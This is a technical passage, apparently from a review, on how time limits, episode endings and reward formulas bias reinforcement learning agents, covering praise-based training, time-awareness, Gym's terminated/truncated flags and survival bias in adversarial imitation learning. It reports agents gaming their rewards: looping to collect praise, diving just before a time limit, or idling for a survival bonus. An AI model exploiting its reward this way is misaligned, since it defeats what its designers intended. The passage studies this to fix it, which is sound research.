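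An agent that looks ahead can also learn where the goal is. A short-sighted one learns only which action its trainer liked in each place, so the trainer has to micromanage it, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) put it. To test whether agents had learned where the goal was, Knox and Stone took those that had reached the water five times and started them from ten cells off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from every cell within 100 steps. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route near the end. Nine of the 19 agents found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1 and none at discount factors below 0.9. The agents may also have explored different amounts of the maze during training, which could account for some of the difference in the first test.

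### The cost of looking ahead in larger tasks

Recalculating every value 40 times per step is easy in a maze of 30 cells but impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tried a more practical planner, which simulates paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and so mostly updates the values of nearby cells. With this planner, the median agent in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99 took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 with the full planner.

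They think praise again kept the agent from the goal. Every cell starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of the cells the agent has visited. The agent then prefers those cells to unfamiliar ones, so it stays near them and receives more praise there. The trainer can't praise the last few steps to the water if the agent never gets that far. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation, since many distant cells are still at zero.

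With the practical planner, the continuing version was not significantly better than the episodic one, though it may have made agents less likely to relapse. Of the agents that completed a perfect trip early on, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version, but these samples are too small to be conclusive. When Knox and Stone made the mountain car task continuing and reused the recordings of the 19 trainers, performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 up. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average. However, it did best at γ = 0.7 and poorly above 0.9.

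In the episodic maze with the pit, the practical planner did better than the full one. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the practical planner was worse at finding positive circuits. If so, a better planner can make an agent with the wrong objective less useful.

In the continuing version, falling into the pit returned the agent to the start, just as reaching the water did, so the only penalties were the scolding and the lost time. This is harmless in a maze, but treating failure this way would understate the seriousness of a failure that the agent can't recover from. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and left long-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a goal for research.

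### What people mean by praise

The three papers by Knox and Stone share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other, but a psychology study provides independent support. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. After each move, the trainer set a slider between a mild electric shock, worth −1, and a few treats, worth +1. One loop, along the path and back through the garden, earned the dog a net 1.20 points on average. Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave feedback that rewarded at least one loop.

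Thirty-five of these trainers thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they did not assume that dogs ignore the future. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate that an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand it that way. This would also explain why γ = 0 works well, since an agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted praise is in effect treating praise as a label for correct actions. But the interpretation doesn't fit a second large group of trainers, who praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house.

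Trainers became less generous over time. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. After two days of perfect behaviour the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average reward for the loop was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people kept praising the individual correct steps. Knox and Stone's four-minute sessions may therefore overstate the problem for an agent that someone trains over a long period.

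Researchers have since tried to design algorithms that fit this use of praise. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that standard reinforcement learning has had limited success with human feedback, and that algorithms need a better model of what the feedback means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the example of teaching an agent to walk clockwise around the edge of a room. An ordinary agent rewarded at each corner would learn to stay at one corner and keep collecting the reward.

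Leaving out praise altogether is an option, but *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, warns that this may remove information an agent needs for complex tasks. The problem remained open in 2025, when *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* tried to make TAMER more robust to excessive praise.

Another approach is to ask for feedback only after the episode ends. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), an agent has to collect three coins and then reach a goal, and it receives a single grade after a fixed number of steps. The grade is lowest if the agent ends in a danger zone, rises with each coin, and is highest if the agent has all three coins and has reached the goal, so going round in circles earns nothing extra. Researchers who train agents on people's comparisons between episodes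 can also make every episode the same length, so that the agent has no ending to avoid. However, the grades in the coin task came from a programmed rule, and a person grading whole episodes might be less consistent.

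## Time limits treated as real endings

Designers usually cap the length of a training episode, because an agent stuck in a corner could otherwise stay there for the rest of training and learn about little else. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two uses of such a limit. In the first, the limit is part of the task, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can in the time allowed. In the second, the task has no natural end, and the designer resets the environment periodically only to give the agent more varied experience.

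Each situation needs its own correction, but in 2018 researchers often made neither. Their programs left the time out of the agent's observations, stopped the episode at the limit and counted all later reward as zero, as if the robot had fallen.

### When the limit belongs to the task

An agent working to a deadline needs to know how much time it has left. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness, and they provide it by adding the remaining time to the agent's observations. The value estimate V(s, k) then depends on both the state s and the number of steps left, k. After a step with reward r to a state s′, the target for the estimate is

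- r, if the episode ends, whether at the time limit or earlier
- r + γV(s′, k − 1), otherwise

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, without discounting, in episodes of 100 steps. If it is upright after 10 steps, it can still earn 90 points, but in the same pose after 99 steps it can earn only 1. An agent that can't observe the time has to use the same estimate of future reward for both situations, so it learns a value somewhere in between that is wrong for both. Pardo and colleagues call this state-aliasing, because different states look identical to the agent.

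The time limit looks to such an agent like a random chance that the episode will end, and the chance depends on the agent's own behaviour. With a limit of T steps, the episode ends in the starting state once in every T steps if the agent stays there throughout, but never if it always leaves at once. The value of a state therefore shifts whenever the policy changes, even though the task is the same.

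The simplest demonstration is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B and gain 1 point. It can't leave state B, and it loses 1 point for each step it spends there. The best plan is to wait and then jump on the final step. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't learn this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver behind slow traffic has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better. With one place to go and ten steps left, waiting succeeds about 99.9% of the time and repeated overtaking only about 89%, assuming the car stays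 where it was in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. Agents with a clock learned to take more risks as time ran short. Agents without one could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mixture varied between training runs.

Hiding the clock can also make an agent chase rewards it has no time to reach. In a small grid, one corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20. Each move costs 1 point, staying put is free, and the episode stops after three steps. Pardo and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for each action in each cell. With a clock, the agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise to stay put. Without a clock, it always set off. Episodes started from random cells, so about a third of its moves fell on the last step and had a target of −1, while the rest bootstrapped from the next cell.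 Away from the goals, the value of a cell therefore settled at

V(s) = ⅔(−1 + γV(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. At γ = 0.99, a cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, and by this formula the cells two, three and four moves away are worth about 31, 20 and 12. But an agent four moves away can't arrive in three steps. It loses about 3 points by trying, when it could have stayed put and lost nothing.

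Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the observations in 19 standard control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that relies on value estimates, using ten runs per task. At γ = 0.99, agents that couldn't see the remaining time often did as well at first as those that could, but then stopped improving. As a robot gets better at staying upright, it reaches the limit more often, so its value estimates conflict more. At γ = 1, where the missing rewards count in full, training without the remaining time often collapsed.

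The two kinds of agent also behaved differently. In 300-step episodes, the Hopper with a clock hopped forward efficiently and then dived just before the end. The dive gained distance, and the fall lost no reward because the episode was over. Without a clock and at γ = 1, a Hopper learned to stay in place and collect at least the survival bonus, like the standing robots described earlier.

### When the limit only serves training

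Diving is useless if the robot needs to keep hopping afterward. For a task without a natural end, the learner should estimate the rewards that would have followed the cut. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The target is

- r, if the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls
- r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

Here s′ is the last state before the reset, not the first state of the next episode. The agent doesn't need to observe the time remaining, because the limit no longer affects a state's value.

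Without this correction, identical states again receive conflicting targets. A robot that could earn 1 point per step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. In the middle of an episode, the target for a step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the same step falls at the time limit, the target is 1. The estimate ends up between the two, so the agent undervalues the state. When future rewards are negative, the agent overvalues the state instead. For example, if an agent loses a point per step in a maze, the target at the time limit leaves out the losses still to come, so the places where it was wandering look better than they are.

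In the two-goal grid, agents trained this way on the same three-step episodes learned to head for the 50-point goal from every cell, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. The uncorrected agent headed for the nearest goal, which is wrong with or without the time limit. With the limit, it headed for goals it couldn't reach in three steps, and without it, it chose the smaller goal when it had time to reach the larger one.

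The correction also let robots learn long tasks from short episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained the Hopper and Walker2d on short episodes (200 steps according to the paper's introduction, 300 according to the section on the experiment) and tested them for up to a million steps. The corrected agents did significantly better than ordinary PPO, and one Hopper kept hopping for the full million steps, or about two hours. In another task, which had no natural end, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The corrected agent again reached far more targets.

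Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them during training. Zhang and Sutton reported that a large buffer could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, averaging over 30 runs. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. Where an agent runs out of time depends on how it was behaving, so a buffer that records timeouts as real endings fills up with endings from policies the agent has abandoned, and a larger buffer keeps them for longer.

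### How much the correction matters

Later results are mixed. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which draws on more than 250,000 experiments in five robot tasks, found that how time limits were handled made no difference, probably because the limits were 1,000 steps long. It recommends no special handling when limits are that long.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. For an agent that earns the same reward at every step, treating the limit as an ending removes a share γ^k of the true value when k steps remain. At γ = 0.99, the average loss over an episode is about 10% with a limit of 1,000 steps, 31% with 300 and 78% with 50. Pardo and colleagues add other reasons why agents without a clock often do well. The observations may contain clues about the time, such as the distance travelled, or the agent may rarely meet the same state at different times.

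But Reda and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found gains at 1,000 steps. So did Rudin and colleagues, who reset their robots after the same number of steps, or 20 seconds. Bootstrapping at the reset raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% and made the value estimates more accurate, though the robots could also learn without it. Both teams' learners depended heavily on value estimates. Reda and colleagues' algorithm computes each target from one reward and an estimate, and Rudin and colleagues collected only about 25 steps per robot before each update. This could explain why the correction helped them more, but nobody has tested it directly.

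### Separating "terminated" from "truncated"

Part of the problem lay in the software. Most researchers used OpenAI's Gym library, the predecessor of Gymnasium. After each step, a Gym environment returned a flag called "done", which was true if the episode had ended for any reason. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was responsible, but many programmers didn't know about it. Their value target was

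r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

which drops the future value at every ending. The corrected version is

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" is true only if the task itself has ended.

According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes*, most deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect because they treated time limits as real endings. That version of Gym added optional "terminated" and "truncated" flags to separate the two cases. The Farama Foundation's *v0.26.0 Release Notes* report that the flags then became the default, and Gymnasium has used them ever since. In July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

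Environments in Google's TensorFlow Agents return a discount factor instead of "done". The Gym developers considered this design, as well as a version of "done" that carried extra information. They rejected both partly because old programs would have kept running without an error, so nobody would have noticed that they treated time limits as real endings. Instead, the developers increased the number of returned values from four to five, which broke old programs and forced their owners to look at the code.

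Even with separate flags for termination and truncation, a designer still has to decide which to use. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash just afterward, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, which is safer but slower. The right choice depends on whether the designer wants to win that race or train a car that keeps driving. Gymnasium also counts a robot leaving its permitted area as truncation, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats a human supervisor's emergency stop the same way.

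The opposite mistake is to bootstrap through a real ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the learner then credits a state with rewards that can never arrive. The program doesn't crash, so the only symptom may be poor learning. The book suggests automatically checking that the target equals the immediate reward at every terminal step.

Even code with the right flags can bootstrap from the wrong state. Simulators that run thousands of robots often reset each one automatically and return the first state of its next episode, so the final state before the reset is lost. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, changed their simulator to return that final state as well. They stored it in the replay buffer, instead of a value computed at the time, because the learner may reuse the step much later, after its policy and value estimates have changed. With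 this and several other changes, the SAC algorithm matched PPO on seven legged robots, but they didn't test the time-limit correction separately.

A program that divides its experience into batches can also cut an episode in the middle. The episode has not ended, so the learner should again use a value estimate for what follows. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, handles terminations, truncations and batch edges separately.

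### Quick success and likely success

Even with correct flags, discounting still favours quick successes, as Adalat and colleagues showed, because stopping at success is a real termination. The table extends the earlier example of a quick policy (80% success after 10 steps) and a careful one (90% after 40) to other endings and discount factors.

| How the episode ends | γ | Quick policy | Careful policy |
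|---|---|---|---|
| At success | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Always after 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| At success | 0.9995 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| At success | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The quick policy scores higher only in the first row. Running every episode to 100 steps and giving the reward at the end restores the correct order, but shrinks the gap between the policies from 0.10 to less than 0.04. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a guaranteed success would be worth only about 0.00004 points at the start, and the learner would have trouble detecting any difference between the policies. Raising the discount factor avoids this but makes mistakes in handling time limits more harmful, as when the agents without a clock collapsed at γ = 1. Adalat and colleagues include the elapsed time in the state of their theoretical model, so a policy can depend on how much time remains.

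### Learning without a value estimate

Partial-episode bootstrapping works well only if the agent's value estimate at the time limit is accurate. If training episodes always start in the same place and stop early, the agent may never see what happens after the cutoff, which would leave its estimate a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states.

Monte Carlo methods have no such estimate. They learn from the complete return of each episode, which is the sum of the rewards the agent actually received. They avoid one of the errors in the two-goal grid, since value can't spread from a goal that the agent never reached. They can also use a clock, and need one to solve the Last Moment problem. But when an episode is truncated, the sum stops there, and they have no estimate to replace the missing rewards.

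One workaround is to let the episode run on. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, needed complete returns to train a value estimate before reinforcement learning began. They extended each episode past its usual limit until the remaining rewards were too heavily discounted to matter. If no reward is larger than r_max and the designer accepts an error of τ, the number of extra steps is

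ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 point and an accepted error of 1 point, this comes to about 460 extra steps. That lengthens a 1,000-step episode by less than half, but makes a 50-step episode about ten times as long. At γ = 1 the method fails because later rewards are not discounted.

This limitation affects GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm widely used to train language models. As *Learning Without Critics* (2025) explains, GRPO drops the value estimate, uses the returns of whole episodes and often sets γ to 1. It compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this average estimates only the value of the starting state, so the algorithm can't bootstrap from a later one. When a length limit cuts off a response, GRPO therefore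 can't estimate what the rest would have earned, and the designer has to decide how to score the unfinished part.

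## Survival bias in adversarial imitation learning

In the cases so far, people wrote the reward themselves or gave it by pressing keys. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier produces the reward by scoring how closely the agent's behavior resembles an expert's. The formula that turns this score into a reward can act as a survival bonus or a step cost, even though nobody chose to include either.

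### A reward for resembling the expert

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But small errors take the agent into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016 to avoid this. The agent trains in the environment and receives reward for behaviour that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as the expert's.

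*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes GAIL as a game between the two networks. The agent acts for a while with its current policy. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of the expert's steps and the agent's, and learns to output D(s, a), the probability that an action a in state s came from the expert. The agent receives a reward that rises with D, improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats. (The original GAIL paper defines D the other way round, as the probability that the step did not come from the expert.)

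A discriminator that is as accurate as possible outputs

D = p_E/(p_E + p_A)

where p_E is the share of the expert's steps that consist of this state and action, and p_A is the same share for the agent. If only the expert ever does something, D is 1. If only the agent does it, D is 0. Once the agent copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere.

GAIL needs few demonstrations. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, 200 steps from four expert episodes are enough for most MuJoCo robots, though the agent itself may need to practice for 25 million steps.

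### Three formulas and their signs

Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. All of them rise with D, but they differ in sign.

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

GAIL usually uses the first formula, −ln(1 − D). It is never negative, so every step gives the agent some reward, however little the step resembles the expert's behaviour. If the value of an ending is zero, the agent gets more reward by staying in the episode.

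The second reward, ln D, is never positive. Suppose a walking robot copies its expert perfectly, so that D is 0.5 at every step. At γ = 0.99, walking forever gives a return of about −69. The expert never falls, so the discriminator might give falling a D of 0.001, a reward of about −6.9, but the robot receives it only once because the episode then ends. The perfect imitator would therefore gain about 62 points by falling over.

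The third formula is the sum of the first two. It comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. This reward can be positive or negative, and for a perfect imitator it is zero at every step, so continuing is worth the same as ending the episode. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its rewards are mostly negative at first. If D is 0.1 at every step, an episode that never ends returns about −220. Agents with this reward therefore often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

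Different implementations of GAIL can be biased in opposite directions, so knowing that a researcher used GAIL does not necessarily tell you which way the agent was biased. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests in which the agent can either move between two states until a 10-step limit or end the episode early. Every step is worth +1 in one test and −1 in the other. They ran three public implementations of GAIL with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert in the +1 test, where the agent should survive, but did worse than random actions in the −1 test. The third succeeded only in the −1 test, where the agent should end the episode early.

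### A three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues show how the positive reward can favour an agent that wastes time over one that copies the expert exactly. In their three-state environment, the expert moves from the start to the middle state and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can also move from the middle back to the start.

Suppose the agent takes one detour, so that its path is start, middle, start, middle, goal. Half of the expert's steps go from start to middle, and so do two of the agent's four, so D for this step is 0.5. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is ½/(½ + ¼) = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D for that step is 0. The rewards are then

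- start to middle: −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.693
- middle to goal: −ln(1 − 2/3) = 1.099
- middle to start: −ln(1 − 0) = 0

At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099, or about 1.78. The detour adds another 0.693 and delays the final reward only slightly, for a return of about 2.44. Going back and forth forever earns 0.693 on every second step, for a return of 0.693/(1 − 0.99²), or about 34.8. The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Using base 10 divides every return by the same number, so the conclusion is the same.

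The discriminator is working correctly here. It gives no reward for the backward step and the highest reward for the step that finishes the task. The agent still goes back because it can then repeat a rewarded step, much as the agents in Knox and Stone's maze went in circles to collect praise. With these rewards, the expert's path earns a higher return than the single detour only if γ is below about 0.73.

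In a real training run, the discriminator would keep learning. If the agent never reached the goal, D for the final step would move towards 1, and the reward for that step would rise. But to outweigh endless looping at γ = 0.99, the reward would have to reach about 34.5, which requires D to be within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 1. Programs commonly cap the reward well below 34.5.

### Hopper without demonstrations, and robot arms with 600

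If the positive reward acts as a survival bonus, it should work on some tasks even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned 0.693 points and the agent had no information about the expert. The agent still reached about 1,000 points on Hopper's real reward, a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. Hopper's real reward includes 1 point for each step the robot survives, so a robot that only stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps would score about as much. A good score on a task like this is weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

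The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. The researchers also simulated a Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. One task was to reach a particular block in as few steps as possible, and another was to push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the positive reward and endings worth zero, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. It learned quickly once the researchers changed how they treated episode endings.

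### Learning what an ending is worth

Their remedy is to let the discriminator judge the ending too. Whenever an episode terminates, in the expert's recordings or in the agent's own experience, they add a step into an absorbing state and a step from that state to itself. An extra input tells the networks whether a state is the absorbing one, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so it has a learned reward r(s_a) in place of the usual zero. If the agent's last real action is a_T in state s_T, the return from that action is

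R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a) + γ² r(s_a) + …

In the three-state example, the expert finishes and stays in the absorbing state. Suppose the discriminator gives that state a D of 0.5, which is the value D takes when the agent ends up there as often as the expert does. If the other rewards stay as before, the returns are as follows.

| Path | Ending worth zero | Ending with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
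| Straight to the goal | 1.78 | 69.7 |
| One detour | 2.44 | 69.0 |
| Back and forth forever | 34.8 | 34.8 |

If the agent hardly ever finished, the absorbing state would appear mostly in the expert's data. The discriminator's output D for that state would then rise, making finishing even more attractive.

For a walking robot, the same method has the opposite effect. The expert rarely falls, so the absorbing state appears mostly in the agent's data and gets a low D. If D is 0.1, the ln D reward makes the time after a fall worth about −228, far worse than the −69 for walking forever. The researcher no longer has to know in advance whether endings are good or bad, although endings still give the agent information about the task.

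Since the absorbing state never changes, its total reward has a simple closed form:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the absorbing state's value with this formula was much less stable in practice than letting the agent estimate it by bootstrapping. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the formula multiplies r(s_a) by 99 when γ = 0.99. If a discriminator update moves D from 0.5 to 0.55, the positive reward rises by 0.1, but the value of every ending immediately rises by about 10. With bootstrapping, the same change affects the value gradually.

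The full algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, combines the learned ending with the AIRL reward. It also reuses past experience, which cut the amount of practice needed by a factor of about 10 on average. Because reusing experience is a separate improvement from the learned ending, this reduction is not evidence that the treatment of endings works. The robot-arm comparison is better evidence for that.

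### Rewards that can punish as well as praise

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) argues that the reward formula can solve the problem without a learned ending. It calls a reward neutral if it can be positive or negative, and tests one such reward, the AIRL formula.

They start from an idealised discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating returns

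0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618. If the discriminator instead gives −R for a wrong action, alternating returns −R + γR − γ²R + …, or −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing. Ending the episode another way is also worse, because the last action receives −R instead of R.

The proof shows that the expert's behaviour is optimal under this reward, but an agent that is still learning may not be able to reproduce it. If only three in ten of its actions match the expert's, it loses 0.4R per step on average and does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the early endings that Kostrikov and colleagues describe.

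Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent has to avoid lava. The agents trained on 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. These are their success rates, including an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5:

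| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5, untrained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive reward failed everywhere, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. A constant negative reward solved Empty without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the negative reward there. This mirrors the Hopper result.

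The learned ending did poorly in GoToDoor, where its 26% is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues think this happened because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. The discriminator can give a low reward for opening the wrong door, but only for one step. After that, the agent receives the absorbing state's reward forever, whichever door it opened. One could give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, but they did not test this.

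The evidence for the neutral reward is weaker than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 97% and 93% in GoToDoor is about two episodes out of 60. Jena and colleagues also tested their own version of the learned ending, built on PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience as the original algorithm does. They found that this version learned slowly even in the worlds with only one ending.

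### The sign of the reward or the value of the ending

Two larger comparisons from 2021 seem to conflict on what matters. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on six standard control tasks, training agents with PPO on five expert episodes. Four of the formulas are shown below, with scores scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's level.

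| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The positive reward worked on every task, while the neutral reward, which Jena and colleagues had found best, failed on three. Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, and that the opposite bias, towards ending early, is much more common.

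Their choice of tasks makes the first of these conclusions doubtful. In the first four tasks, the episode ends early if the robot fails, typically by falling, so a reward that favours survival helps. HalfCheetah and Reacher normally run for a fixed number of steps, and all four rewards did about equally well on them. Only BipedalWalker can also end in success, when the robot reaches the end of the course, so survival bias was less likely to do the harm it did to the robot arms and in the grid worlds. Wang and Li also don't mention treating endings specially in their experiments. Their results are what one would expect if endings were worth zero and the sign of the reward determined whether the robot tried to stay up.

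The results for e^D show that a reward can be positive and still work poorly. This reward lies between 1 and about 2.7, so even an action that looks nothing like the expert's earns 1 point. Wang and Li suspect that this guaranteed point disrupts early learning. It acts as a large survival bonus added to a small reward for imitation, like the 5-point bonus that led Reda and colleagues' walker to balance without walking. Using D itself as the reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, worked on all six tasks.

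Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations against each other in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, randomly varying over 50 design choices, including the reward formula and the learned ending. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer episodes generally indicate better behaviour. The team compared each option by its 95th percentile score, roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random settings of the other choices.

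When endings were worth zero, the positive reward did much better than the others on the variable-length tasks. Its lead disappeared when the researchers turned on the learned ending. They conclude that without the learned ending, learning depended largely on the reward's bias and not on imitation. With the learned ending, the AIRL reward was best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations and ln D was only slightly worse, while the positive reward fell behind on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen.

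Orsini and colleagues' results without the learned ending agree with Wang and Li's and explain them. The sign of the reward matters a great deal when endings are worth zero, and much less once the agent learns their value. The learning algorithm may account for part of the remaining difference. Most of Orsini and colleagues' conclusions come from algorithms that reuse old experience, and when Wang and Li replaced PPO with one of these, TD3, the neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker. The ln D reward failed on that task with every algorithm they tried.

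The reward formula can also matter for reasons unrelated to episode endings. On two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, the positive reward, −ln(1 − D), did best, even though the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps and it could not gain by surviving longer. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because of how each formula penalises differences from the expert. Training with the AIRL reward minimises a measure with no upper limit, so the penalty for doing something the expert never did can be infinite. The measure behind −ln(1 − D) is bounded. The human demonstrators chose when to stop, sometimes after more than 200 steps, so the agent could not match their behaviour exactly, and a bounded penalty may work better despite this mismatch.

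The conflict with Jena and colleagues' results is harder to settle. Their neutral reward succeeded without a learned ending, while the same formula failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d in Wang and Li's tests. Differences between the tasks may explain this too. The neutral reward starts out mostly negative, so it encourages an untrained agent to end the episode. In a grid world, where the goal is about ten steps away, this leads the agent to try the exits, one of which is correct. But a robot that ends its episode quickly has fallen over. Orsini and colleagues included no task with both good and bad endings, so they did not test the case in which the learned ending did worst.

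### Fixed rewards and a stable closed form

Later methods often drop the separate reward. They learn only a value for each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and the reward is whatever would make those values consistent. IQ-Learn, a leading method of this kind, set the value of an ending to zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) showed that a common version of IQ-Learn is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a positive one for every step in the expert's data and a negative one for every step in the agent's.

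The closed form for the absorbing state's value, r_A/(1 − γ), was unstable for Kostrikov and colleagues, but it becomes usable with fixed rewards because it no longer changes during training. Here r_A is the reward for the data the state appears in. In the Humanoid experiments the rewards were +2 and −2 and γ was 0.99, so an ending was worth +200 in the expert's data and −200 in the agent's. If both the expert and the agent reach the same ending, its value is trained toward both targets, so the method doesn't treat every ending as a failure.

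Al-Hafez and colleagues then removed this treatment on Humanoid. This was a clean test because only the value of the ending changed. With the treatment, the agent learned the task, and its value estimate for actions that led to a fall approached −200. Without it, the estimate stayed between −2 and −6, and in some training runs the agent never learned the task. In those runs, the average value of carrying on was close to or below the value of falling, so the agent had little reason to stay up. The result shows that having both positive and negative rewards doesn't prevent a bias towards ending episodes early.

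### How methods from 2025 and 2026 handle endings

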